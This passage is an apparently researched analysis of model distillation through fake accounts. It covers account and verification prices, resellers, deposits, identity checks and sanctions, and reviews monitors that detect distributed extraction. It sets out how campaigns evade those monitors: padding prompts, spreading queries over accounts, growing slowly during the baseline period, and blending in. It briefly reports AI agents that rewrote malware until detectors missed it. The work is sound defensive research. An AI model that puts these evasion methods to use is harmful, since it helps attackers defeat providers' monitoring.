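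Twitter then disabled 95% of the accounts that these merchants had registered. The merchants did not noticeably raise their prices, but 90% of the accounts Thomas and colleagues bought right afterwards no longer worked. If only one account in ten works and there are no refunds, a buyer who pays 4 cents per account spends 40 cents for each working one. A good defence can therefore raise the real price of an account even when the list price stays the same.

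The price can also fall when attackers find a way around a check. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, bought phone-verified Google accounts for $85 to $500 per thousand and saw the market price drop by 30–40%. Merchants had found a free texting service that gave out a new phone number for each solved CAPTCHA. They could use that number to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service, and register five Google accounts with each of those. One CAPTCHA, which a human solver would complete for less than a tenth of a cent, could therefore yield 25 accounts.

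In January, Google blocked numbers from such services and allowed only one account per number from other internet phone services and some Indian and Indonesian carriers. The price returned to its earlier level. Merchants could still deliver accounts but had to use other numbers. Google could not block every carrier they used because, although most people verifying through the worst one were abusive, between 91% and 99% at each of the next seven were legitimate.

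More recent prices come from an index that tracks what sellers charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study in *Science* that introduced it, the index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

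| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

Japanese and Australian numbers are expensive because of the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. But an operator can usually choose the country, so the cost of passing a platform's phone check depends largely on the cheapest numbers it accepts. An AI provider that also accepts cheap British numbers therefore gets little protection from the high price of Japanese ones. WhatsApp and Telegram are partial exceptions because their users can see which country a number comes from. This creates demand for local numbers, and verifications on the two apps average about a dollar.

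Cheap verifications also fail more often. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the second seller's use of physical SIM cards instead of virtual numbers, which platforms can recognise more easily.

### Prices of AI accounts and resold access

No comparable index exists for AI accounts. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* gives a price of $15 for credentials stolen from infected computers. Kasada (2026), a security company, counted an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts sold per day in the first quarter of 2026 on the criminal marketplaces it monitors, up from six per day three months earlier. At that rate, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would be about a week's sales. Kasada sells protection against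 such abuse. Also, a count that changes this much could depend heavily on a few large sellers.

Developers can also buy access from a proxy reseller instead of managing accounts themselves. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found that resellers usually charge about one yuan, or roughly 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of Claude tokens. When a provider shuts down one reseller, the businesses that supplied its accounts and phone numbers can sell to another.

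One service's prices give a rough idea of what it pays for accounts. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes Poison Claude, which pools accounts with free credit, such as the $100 Amazon gives new users of the cloud service through which it offers Claude. Poison Claude charges 5–15% of the official token price. Selling all $100 of an account's credit therefore earns it $5 to $15, so it can only make a profit if the account costs less than that.

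Other services use the free versions of chat applications. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn this free access into an API, 93% of which dated from 2026. Most imitate the requests that a provider's own website or app sends. The projects offered 1,588 routes to a model, and 304 of these could select or switch between accounts, which lets an operator use several free allowances. DeepSeek's chat application was among the most common targets, so Chinese developers face this problem too.

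However, buyers who pay low prices do not always get the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked the identity of 24 model offerings at three resellers by comparing their answers with those of known models, and eleven failed. One reseller charged the official GPT-5 price for a model whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Higher prices did not predict better answers. For a developer, this means worse training data, although a competent team could run the same tests before buying in bulk.

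Resellers may also overcount tokens. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found that, for identical requests, five resellers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. At GPT-5's 2025 list price of $1.25 per million input tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 7.5 cents to a request before any discount. A reseller that advertises 86% off may therefore save customers much less, especially on short requests.

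### Cost per exchange

If an account costs P dollars and completes N exchanges before the provider closes it, the account adds P/N dollars to the cost of each exchange. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 667 exchanges. At an assumed price of $5 per account, that adds 0.75 cents per exchange. If the provider closed each account after 71 exchanges, the added cost would be about 7 cents per exchange.

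| Price of an account | Added cost over 667 exchanges | Added cost over 71 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (average US phone verification) | 0.04 cents | 0.4 cents |
| $5 | 0.75 cents | 7 cents |
| $30 | 4.5 cents | 42 cents |
| $100 | 15 cents | $1.41 |

The developer also has to pay for tokens. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5's list price for output was $10 per million tokens. A 1,000-token request with a 3,000-token response cost about 3.1 cents. Including the price of a $5 account, each exchange costs about 3.9 cents if the account lasts 667 exchanges and about 10 cents if it lasts only 71. Long programming requests cost more in tokens, so the account's price matters less.

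At these prices, the hypothetical developer who wants 600,000 exchanges would pay about $18,750 for tokens. If each account lasted 667 exchanges, the accounts would add $4,500, for a total of about $23,000. If each lasted only 71 exchanges, the developer would need about 8,450 accounts, which would cost $42,000 and bring the total to $61,000. That is about 1% of the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3.

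The developer's savings are harder to estimate. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation greatly reduces the time and money companies spend on training, but they give no amount. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign adds. For comparison, buying a similar set of 600,000 worked answers from experts at $1 each would cost $600,000, or about ten times the higher estimate. Even $1 is probably too low for difficult programming tasks.

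Let v be what an exchange is worth to the developer and c the cost of its tokens. A campaign stops being worthwhile when the price of an account exceeds

P = N(v − c)

If tokens cost 3 cents per exchange and each exchange is worth $1 to the developer, an account that lasts 667 exchanges would have to cost about $647 to deter the developer. If it lasted only 71 exchanges, about $69 would be enough. If each exchange were worth only 10 cents, those prices would fall to about $47 and $5. Closing accounts after a tenth as many exchanges therefore has the same effect as making accounts ten times as expensive, and it does not make sign-up harder for honest customers.

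A developer who needs only a narrow skill is even harder to deter, because 6,000 examples would cost roughly $600 even at the higher figure of about 10 cents per exchange.

### Flat prices, free credit and stolen cards

The calculation assumes that the developer pays the official price for tokens, but many operators avoid this. The simplest way is to buy a subscription. Qian describes resellers who split one $200-a-month Claude plan among several customers. If an account could keep up the 857 requests a day that Alibaba's accounts averaged at their peak, a $200 subscription would yield nearly 26,000 exchanges a month at less than 0.8 cents each, including the tokens.

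The operator pays for a subscription in advance, however, so an early ban raises the cost of each exchange. If the ban came after one day, those exchanges would have cost 23 cents each. It takes about a week for the cost to fall to 3.1 cents, the API price of the tokens in the example. A provider that bans such accounts within a few days and gives no refund can therefore make the subscription more expensive per exchange than the API. It can also lower the plan's limits, but that would affect honest programmers who use their whole allowance.

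Free credit also offsets the price of a fake account. Qian lists registering accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 sign-up credit among the resellers' methods. An account that costs $5 and comes with $5 of credit is in effect free. Hou and colleagues found that 35 of 62 services restrict the use of multiple accounts or repeated claims to free allowances, but providers can enforce such rules only if they can tell that two accounts belong to the same person. Ending the free credit would be more reliable, though new customers would lose their free trial.

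With a stolen card, the cardholder or the provider pays for the tokens. Willison, summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, also mentions chargebacks, in which the customer uses the service and then has the bank reverse the payment. Raising the official price does not deter people who never pay it. Stolen cards cost something, and banks eventually block them. Qian could not determine what share of resold access is bought with them.

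Matching the card to a billing address gives only limited protection. Anthropic found a criminal using Claude to develop a shop that sold stolen card records with the cardholders' personal details, including a map of their addresses.

Resellers may also be willing to lose money on access if they can sell the conversations. Several Chinese developers have said the real profit comes from these sales, although Qian could not verify how common this is. If resellers subsidize access this way, a provider could make accounts considerably more expensive before they had to raise their prices.

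### Phone numbers, cards and deposits

Many checks cost the operator very little. OpenAI no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, but it does require one for a customer's first API key, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* Each number can be used for up to three verifications, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*. At the average US price of 26 cents per number, an operator who used each number three times would pay about 9 cents per account. Limiting each number to one account would raise that to 26 cents, which is less than half a cent per exchange for an account used for only 71 exchanges.

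Card checks can also be cheap to pass. OpenAI may place a temporary $5 hold on a card when a customer changes the payment method for the API. This tests whether the card can cover $5 but doesn't charge it. If the money becomes available again quickly, an operator can reuse it to pass the next check, just as one attacker can solve Douceur's puzzles for many identities if they are set one after another.

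A refundable deposit would tie up money for longer. Suppose a provider takes $100 from each new API customer and keeps it if it bans the account for distillation. An operator whose accounts last 71 exchanges would lose $1.41 per exchange, enough to deter a developer who values each exchange at $1. If the accounts last 667 exchanges, the loss falls to 15 cents. The provider would have to hold the deposit for longer than it usually takes to detect a campaign. Otherwise, the operator could close the accounts and get the money back before being detected.

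At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 deposit would cost an honest customer $5 a year in lost interest. If the provider wrongly banned 0.5% of its customers and kept their deposits, the average loss would be 50 cents per customer, but each banned customer would lose the full $100. Students and people in poorer countries might not have $100 to spare. A provider could limit this burden by requiring deposits only from customers who want unusually high usage limits, but an operator with many accounts may not need high limits on any of them. Deposits also wouldn't deter operators who pay with stolen cards.

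### Identity documents and personhood credentials

Anthropic introduced photo ID and selfie checks for some Claude users in April 2026. According to Qian, sellers have responded by using forged documents and deepfakes, and by paying people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. The closest available price is for iris scans from Worldcoin, a project that uses them to give each person a single digital identity. Dealers sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

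A $30 identity would add 4.5 cents to the cost of each exchange if spread over 667 exchanges, or 42 cents if spread over 71. That is a much higher barrier than a phone check, but it would not stop a developer who values each exchange at $1. The price of an identity could rise if a provider required a new person after every ban, because recruiters would eventually run out of people who are easy to reach. It could fall if recruiters sold the same person's identity to many services.

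Honest users would bear most of the burden of identity checks. If a provider checked all of its million customers and each check took five minutes, the customers would spend about 83,000 hours in total. The developer with 200 accounts would pay about $6,000 for identities. Some customers would also lack an acceptable document or would not trust the provider with a face scan. Selective checks like Anthropic's reduce this burden, but the provider first has to detect which accounts are suspicious.

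People whose identities are sold can suffer more serious harm. Qian warns that criminals can reuse their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts and leave them with the legal consequences.

In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to limit accounts per person while revealing less about each user. An issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person and give them one digital credential. The person could use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. Each person would have one fixed pseudonym per website and a different one on every other site, so websites could not combine their records.

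A provider could therefore limit each person to, say, two accounts and make bans last. But a developer could still use its employees' credentials or buy other people's, just as it could with passports. If several organisations issue credentials, one person may also be able to get more than one. Mistaken bans would also be more serious if they lasted, because an honest customer could not open another account.

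A provider can also check who owns its business customers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused access to any entity more than 50% owned by companies based in China or other unsupported regions. The rule affects subsidiaries that sign up under their own names, but not resellers that hide their owners.

### Proof of work

A provider could also demand computing effort instead of money. In a typical proof-of-work scheme, the customer's computer has to find a number that, when hashed together with the request, gives a result beginning with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the provider can check the answer with one hash.

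People first proposed proof-of-work puzzles as a way to make spam expensive. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable or to limit spammers who used other people's infected computers. Using data from a large internet provider, it found that puzzles this hard would keep significant numbers of honest senders from sending their usual amount of email.

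The objection applies even more strongly to a company with its own data centre. If a processor core costs 4 cents an hour to rent, the puzzle would have to keep it busy for 15 minutes to add one cent to the cost of an exchange. An honest customer with a similar computer would wait that long for every answer, while the company could run thousands of puzzles at once. A provider that already charges for tokens could charge the extra cent directly and avoid the delay. Proof of work makes more sense for free services and against attackers who use stolen cards, but attackers can also steal computing power.

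In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) tried to spare honest users by setting harder computational puzzles for queries that reveal more about the model. To estimate how much a query reveals, they trained a group of models on separate parts of the training data and measured how strongly the models agreed on an answer. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any one part of the data. In experiments with image classifiers, the method multiplied an attacker's computing effort by up to 100, while regular users needed at most about twice as long.

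It is unclear whether this would work for a large language model. Training a group of them would be extremely expensive, and text answers don't fall into a few easily compared categories. A developer trying to copy Claude's programming ability would send tasks like those of ordinary customers, so both would get similar puzzles. If puzzles became harder as an account extracted more information, an operator could spread the queries over more accounts.

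### Penalties on the organisation

A penalty on the company behind a campaign would be the same whether the company used 200 accounts or 8,000, though using more accounts might lower its chance of getting caught. If the company faced a 10% chance of losing $10 million, its expected loss would be $1 million, far more than the $61,000 it might spend on tokens and accounts.

A provider could sue for breach of contract, but the person who accepted the terms may be an account dealer the developer has never met. Just Security notes that US law is unclear on whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Unauthorised access charges may fit better when an operator used false credentials, but American courts have little power over people in China. A lawsuit is a more realistic threat to a developer or reseller with assets in the United States.

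Just Security therefore recommends trade sanctions in three stages. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to its Entity List, which requires companies to get a licence before exporting controlled US technology to them. The president would then bar US cloud companies from providing them with computing power for AI training, and freeze the US assets of individuals and resellers involved in the campaigns. If the developers continued, the government would freeze their assets too. Each stage would include conditions for lifting the sanctions.

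Zhipu's record gives some reason to doubt that penalties would deter distillation. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic found it running a large distillation campaign in the summer of 2026. This is not a fair test of a penalty for distillation, because stopping would not have taken Zhipu off the list. But a company already under sanctions has less to lose, and one that struggles to buy advanced chips may have more reason to copy other companies' models.

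Companies can also evade sanctions. Some have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, while others have used data centres in Southeast Asia. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process. And a government must identify the right company to sanction, which is difficult when several developers share one reseller's accounts.

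## How well detection works on distillation traffic

A provider that can't make fake accounts too expensive to use has to detect them. Social platforms' detection methods only partly apply, because AI customers have no friend connections on the service and honest businesses often behave like bots. Prompts alone can expose a narrowly focused campaign if it makes up a large part of the traffic. Researchers have not yet shown that prompts alone can expose a small campaign on a large service, where the provider has to rely mostly on links between accounts.

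### What carries over from social platforms

*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) sorts defences against fake identities into certification by a trusted party, tests of resources, and methods based on social networks. AI providers already use versions of the first two when they check passports or charge for accounts, but they lack the network of trust that the third requires.

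In an account-linking graph, a link suggests common control, so the provider has to spread suspicion instead of trust. It starts from accounts it knows are fake and looks for others with the same payment card, device or network address. A rare trait is much better evidence than a common one. Thirty accounts probably have one operator if they pay with the same card, but probably not if they only share a university network. Weak links, such as a café's wifi, can also group strangers together.

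Behavioural grouping carries over better, because every account in a campaign has to send requests. Anthropic lists the main signs as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content of the kind most valuable for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for throughput on the scale of a large company.

Libon and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attacker can make from the number of different prompts it has, since suitable prompts are expensive to produce in bulk. An attacker that can make more queries than it has prompts may send each prompt several times and keep the best answer. The provider can look for repeated prompts across accounts, though the attacker could use a language model to reword each one cheaply.

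The software that spreads requests over accounts may leave traces too. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) is about this software and cites new-api, a gateway program that can rotate through many API keys. If ten accounts take turns sending 1,000 requests, each sends exactly 100. Unrelated customers would almost never match so closely, whatever they asked about. Even if the operator picked an account at random for each request, most counts would fall between about 80 and 120, which is still suspiciously even for ten separate customers.

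### Detectors that judge one account at a time

Early extraction detectors looked for odd queries within a single account. PRADA (2019) measured the distances between an account's queries. For ordinary queries, these distances tend to follow a bell curve, so PRADA raised an alarm when a statistical test showed that they did not. SEAT (2021) looked for accounts with too many near-identical queries. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) noted that no existing extraction detector combined queries from different users, so an attacker could defeat all of them by opening more accounts.

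*FlowGuard* (2026) tested PRADA and a later detector, FDINet, with all queries under one identity and again with the same total spread over 100 identities. It describes identity-based detectors as failing in the second setting. Its own method ignores identities and blocks any query that would be improbable in normal data. The method protects intrusion-detection software for energy systems from attackers who have no real data and must invent their queries. This approach is much less promising for a language model, because a distiller's programming task usually looks like anyone else's, while invented network traffic can look wrong on its own.

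*ADAGE* (2025), a defence for models that analyse graphs, also examines each user's queries separately and acknowledges that an attacker could split queries across accounts. The defence relies partly on the difficulty of combining the results. These models return lists of numbers, and an attacker has to convert one account's numbers into the form used by another. In a test with two accounts, the attacker learned the conversion by sending some of the same queries from both. A distiller who collects text can skip this step and put answers from 200 accounts straight into one training file.

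*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of recent queries to a language model with past queries to check whether the overall mix has changed. The method is meant to work even if only some of the batch comes from an attacker. A batch can cover one account, a group of accounts or the whole service, but to test a group, the provider first has to know which accounts belong in it.

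### Fifty accounts among real users

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a provider can learn from prompts when it has no other way to link accounts. Khilar used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and treated each IP address as one account. In each test, Khilar replaced 50 accounts with accounts run by a simulated attacker. Each attacker account was about as active as an ordinary user, and together they sent about 1,640 queries a week.

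Khilar's monitor turns every query into numbers that represent its meaning and builds a topic profile for each account. It compares these profiles with the previous four weeks of traffic to measure how far and in what direction each account departs from the usual mix. It searches for a group of accounts that depart together, and raises an alarm if that group scores higher than nearly all the top-scoring groups of earlier weeks.

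Honest users form groups too, such as when hundreds of students ask about the same homework. To be detected, a campaign has to score above what Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive honest group stays below in the remaining 1 − α. The barrier can change quickly, and in one dataset coordination among honest users doubled between two periods.

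Khilar set the tests to raise false alarms in 1% of weeks. In 24 weeks used for developing the monitor, they gave these results:

| Attacker's prompts | Caught by Khilar's group test | Caught by the traffic-batch test |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% | 60% |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% |
| Generated tasks on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Real users' prompts on a narrow subject | 12% | 27% |
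| Random real users' prompts | 1% | 1% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 0.7% | 11.6% |

The traffic-batch test from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* is hard to use because it would raise a false alarm about once every nine weeks. Monitors that judged accounts one by one caught at most 1% of any kind of campaign. When the group test fired, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker, but it flagged only 12–31% of the attacker's accounts, so staff would still have to find the rest.

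An attacker can hide by adding ordinary prompts to every account, which cut the group test's detection rate from 85% to 21–24%. This padding makes an account differ less from the usual mix of prompts, but in the same direction, so Khilar changed the search to compare only directions. In a test on 17 later weeks not used in the design, the new version caught padded campaigns in 50–96% of weeks, while two other detectors caught none. The monitor caught campaigns without padding in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

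These figures are encouraging but come from few weeks of data. Khilar points out that a detector with no false alarms in 24 weeks could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 12%.

The attacker's accounts also made up 14–50% of all accounts in these tests, far more than on a real service. When they made up only 0.4–2.5%, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near 1%. In larger artificial populations, the attacker's accounts still scored above the barrier as a group, but the search picked out other accounts. A better search might therefore help, though the false-alarm rate of one that looked promising never fell below 5%.

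Prompts are much more useful for detection once the provider has identified some of a campaign's accounts by other means. Given 30% of the attacker's accounts, Khilar's method found 96–100% of the full set. This test was generous, because the method was also given the size of the campaign and Khilar set the threshold using the test data. Still, if a shared payment card exposed 60 of the hypothetical developer's 200 accounts, comparing prompts could help the provider find many of the other 140.

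Real campaigns could be easier or harder to catch than Khilar's. At Khilar's rate of 1,640 queries a week, collecting 600,000 exchanges would take seven years. A faster campaign needs busier accounts or more of them, and both give a provider more evidence. But WildChat consists of consumer chats, and automated business traffic may contain many more honest groups that look coordinated.

### What it costs to blend in

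Some campaigns can escape any test based on prompts because honest groups ask the same kinds of questions. Khilar shows that if such a group appears in a share π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most α can catch the campaign with probability at most α/π. If α is 1% and such groups appear in one week out of five, the chance of catching the campaign is at most 5%. Requests relayed from real users, like those in Moonshot's campaign, come close to this case.

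Developers who choose their own prompts have to give up useful data to stay hidden. The campaign that is hardest to detect uses real users' prompts, with slightly more of the useful kind. Let p be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful to the developer and n the number of queries it sends. Against a provider that already watches the right accounts, the developer can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

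useful queries to those an ordinary mix would contain. In Khilar's data p was 1.48%. Over 12 weeks at 1,640 queries a week, an ordinary mix contains about 291 useful queries, and the developer can add about 51. The result depends heavily on p. Someone who wants programming data from a service that people mostly use for programming can send an ordinary mix and find most of the answers useful.

The provider usually does not know which accounts to watch, so the developer can also make each account pose as an ordinary customer who works on the right subject. Let A be the number of accounts on the service, q the share that work on that subject, and w the number of weeks. A monitor that sees only each account's subject will miss the campaign if it has fewer than about

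√(2Aq ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q)))

accounts. For 100,000 accounts, q = 0.25% and 12 weeks, this is about 14. For 10 million accounts, a quarter of which belong to programmers, the formula gives about 1,600. At ten requests a day each, those would collect more than 1.3 million exchanges in the 12 weeks. A real provider also sees payments and network addresses, so an operator would have to hide those links as well.

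Khilar measured how much blending in reduces what a campaign gains by training a small model on the answers to 3,000 queries from each kind of campaign and testing it on school maths. The campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did. The test covered only one skill, which the small model lacked. The loss could be smaller for a developer who can use a wider range of answers or who collects for longer.

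An attacker who understands the monitor can evade detection more easily. In one test, Khilar gave the most distinctive queries to five of the attacker's accounts. The original search flagged those five and missed the other 45. In another test, the campaign started small and grew during the weeks that the monitor used as its record of normal traffic. Detection rates fell sharply for every detector, and almost to zero for two of them. Keeping an older record would avoid this, but the record would go out of date as honest users' interests change. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, later produced false alarms in 12% of weeks.

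### How many accounts providers ban, and how fast

Providers have much more evidence than Khilar's monitor had, and they report many bans. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report from October 2026, 许 reported that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they started an attack. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's weekly bans rose markedly over the summer, and that once the company identifies one account in a network, it bans the linked accounts too.

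Anthropic reports banning 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). That is about 55,000 a week, so the distillation bans amount to perhaps a week or two of its normal enforcement. Neither company's count shows how many distillation accounts the company missed.

The time before a ban is more informative because it limits what each account can collect. In two hours, an account working at the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts could send about 71 requests, the shorter lifetime in the cost examples above. The average account in Xiaomi's campaign would have sent about one request in that time, which is hardly enough to recognise a pattern. Bans within two hours are therefore most plausible for very busy accounts and for those whose prompts plainly try to extract hidden reasoning.

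The two-hour figure also describes only some of the accounts Anthropic caught. Whole campaigns can last much longer. The one OpenAI reported in September ran for about four weeks before the company fully disrupted it.

### False alarms among ten million accounts

A detector that is right about nearly every account can still flag more honest customers than fakes, because fakes are rare. Imagine a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fake, and a detector that catches 90% of the fakes. It catches 22,500. The rest of the result depends on the false-positive rate, which applies to the 9,975,000 honest accounts:

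| False-positive rate | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 96% |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 69% |
| 1% | About 100,000 | 18% |

Nearly a third of automatic bans would hit honest customers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and more than four fifths would at 1%. Human reviewers could correct these mistakes, but at five minutes per account, they would need about 2,700 hours at the lower rate and 10,200 at the higher one. The 90% detection rate may also be optimistic. Fakes make up only 0.25% of these accounts, and Khilar found no detector that worked from prompts alone even in a range where fakes were more common.

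Combining independent signs makes detection much more accurate. Suppose a shared device is 100 times as common among fake accounts as among honest ones, and an account with this sign has about a 20% chance of being fake. A second, unrelated sign that is just as strong raises the chance to 96%. The second sign adds very little if it has the same cause as the first. For example, accounts may share an address and keep the same working hours because their users work in the same office.

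The only false-positive rate that Anthropic has published for these defences is for its classifier that detects attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. 许 reports that this rate is below 0.1%. It does not measure how often Anthropic mistakes an honest customer's account for a fake one.

Error rates per request and per account can also differ widely. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, a programmer whose coding agent sends 300 a day has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag each day. Banning accounts after a single flag would soon remove many of the best customers. Requiring several flags would protect most of them, but anyone whose normal work resembles extraction would still be flagged repeatedly.

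Anthropic responds to some repeated attempts to extract reasoning with measures that are easier to reverse than a ban. According to 许, accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Honest customers sometimes pay for a request blocked by mistake, but they keep their accounts.

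### Honest customers who look like distillers

Companies that evaluate AI models will trigger more false alarms than most customers, because they send large sets of test questions, often on one subject and with the same wording around each question. Khilar simulated this by having 3 or 10 accounts work through a set of school maths problems. The group test raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, as often as for distillation, because it had detected a coordinated change of subject, which evaluation firms also produce for a harmless purpose.

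Companies that build agents can look like distillers. Their software may put the same long instructions before every customer's task and send requests all day. A legitimate reseller or aggregator sends requests from thousands of people through a few accounts, much as a proxy reseller does. Some customers also have permission to distil. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others offer business customers tools for this purpose, and the Frontier Model Forum cites adapting models to fields such as the life sciences as an example of use that a developer may authorise.

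A provider can ask such customers to register and then exempt them from some checks, but distillers will try to qualify for the exemption. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all three. It would have to check evaluation firms just as carefully and keep monitoring them afterwards, since a real firm could sell the answers it collects from the model.

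Providers also lose money by refusing distillers, who are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At GPT-5's 2025 list prices, each trillion would bring in between $1.25 million (all input) and $10 million (all output). Anthropic acknowledged that doing nothing is the easier choice for a provider. A company under financial pressure may therefore set its thresholds high to protect revenue as well as honest customers.

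### Mixed traffic and text the provider does not keep

When a reseller mixes distillation with other people's requests, the provider can ban the reseller's whole pool of accounts instead of trying to separate the two. The pool breaks the provider's rules whether or not anyone trains a model on the answers. Mixing then mostly hides which developer is doing the distillation. Banning a lawful aggregator because of one bad customer would be unfair, so the provider needs the aggregator to reveal which customer sent each request.

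Distillation through stolen API keys is harder to detect because the thief's requests come from an account with a real owner. A sudden change in the subject or volume of requests may expose the theft, and the provider can then replace the key without closing the account.

Under zero data retention, the provider can still screen each request as it arrives, so a classifier for reasoning extraction may work as usual. A monitor like Khilar's may not, because it compares queries across accounts and with several weeks of earlier traffic. A provider could store a numerical summary of each account's topics instead of the text, if its agreement with the customer allowed that. Otherwise, the provider would have to rely on payment details, network addresses, volume and timing. Timing patterns, such as those produced by a request dispatcher, may be particularly useful in this case and against relayed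 requests whose text is ordinary.

Comparing customers' queries creates a privacy risk even when the provider is allowed to keep them. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* warns that a detector that keeps one log for all users could leak information about what others have asked. If the detector reacts to a query because it closely matches an earlier one, the sender can learn that someone else probably sent something similar. A company could use this to test whether a competitor had asked about a particular product. The provider could make such tests harder by delaying action or by basing alarms on many queries instead of one match, but delay also gives a distiller more time.

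### Sharing evidence between companies

A developer can use several providers at once, so each may see only part of a campaign. Facebook's SynchroTrap, for example, considered only groups of at least 200 accounts. If a developer ran 70 accounts at each of three companies, no company would see a group that large, but together they would see 210 accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare activity. Anthropic wrote in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Such indicators can include network addresses, email domains and the wording of repeated prompts.

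Sharing works best for things that take a long time to replace. An operator can get a new email address in seconds, but may keep the same payment supplier or gateway software for months. Automation could shorten that time. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. An operator of fake accounts could use bans as feedback in the same way.

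Sharing also spreads errors. If one provider wrongly flags an evaluation firm's network address and two others ban it automatically, the firm loses access to all three, and each ban can look like confirmation of the others. Companies can limit this by treating a shared indicator as a reason to examine an account, and by recording where each piece of evidence first came from.

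## Experiments on making the collected data less useful

A provider that misses some fake accounts can still try to make the data they collect less useful for training another model. It can hide its own model's reasoning, block attempts to extract that reasoning, or alter the answers. Experiments show that all three methods can reduce what the other model learns, but much of the effect often disappears when the attacker adapts.

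### What students learn from summaries

Google briefly showed users the reasoning traces of its Gemini models, then hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of theirs. A summary might show that the model factored an equation and checked both roots, while the full trace also contains the working, the mistakes and the corrections.

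Anthropic trained student models on either full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 or summaries of them, then tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. 许 reports that a student trained on full traces solved 80.4% of the problems, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, or about 43 fewer problems.

The amount of protection depends on the student's score before distillation, which 许 does not give. If the student had started at 60%, full traces would have added 20.4 points, and summaries would have prevented about two fifths of that gain. If it had started at 40%, summaries would have prevented only about a fifth of the gain.

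OpenAI ran a similar experiment on cybersecurity. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, the teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra. It worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of one student, one on the summaries that users see and the other on the full traces, and then gave both a little reinforcement learning. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. These were the scores when the students could use the most tokens, about 520,000:

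| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With only about 16,000 tokens, the result on ExploitBench reversed. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the other student scored 13.6%. Perhaps the other student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

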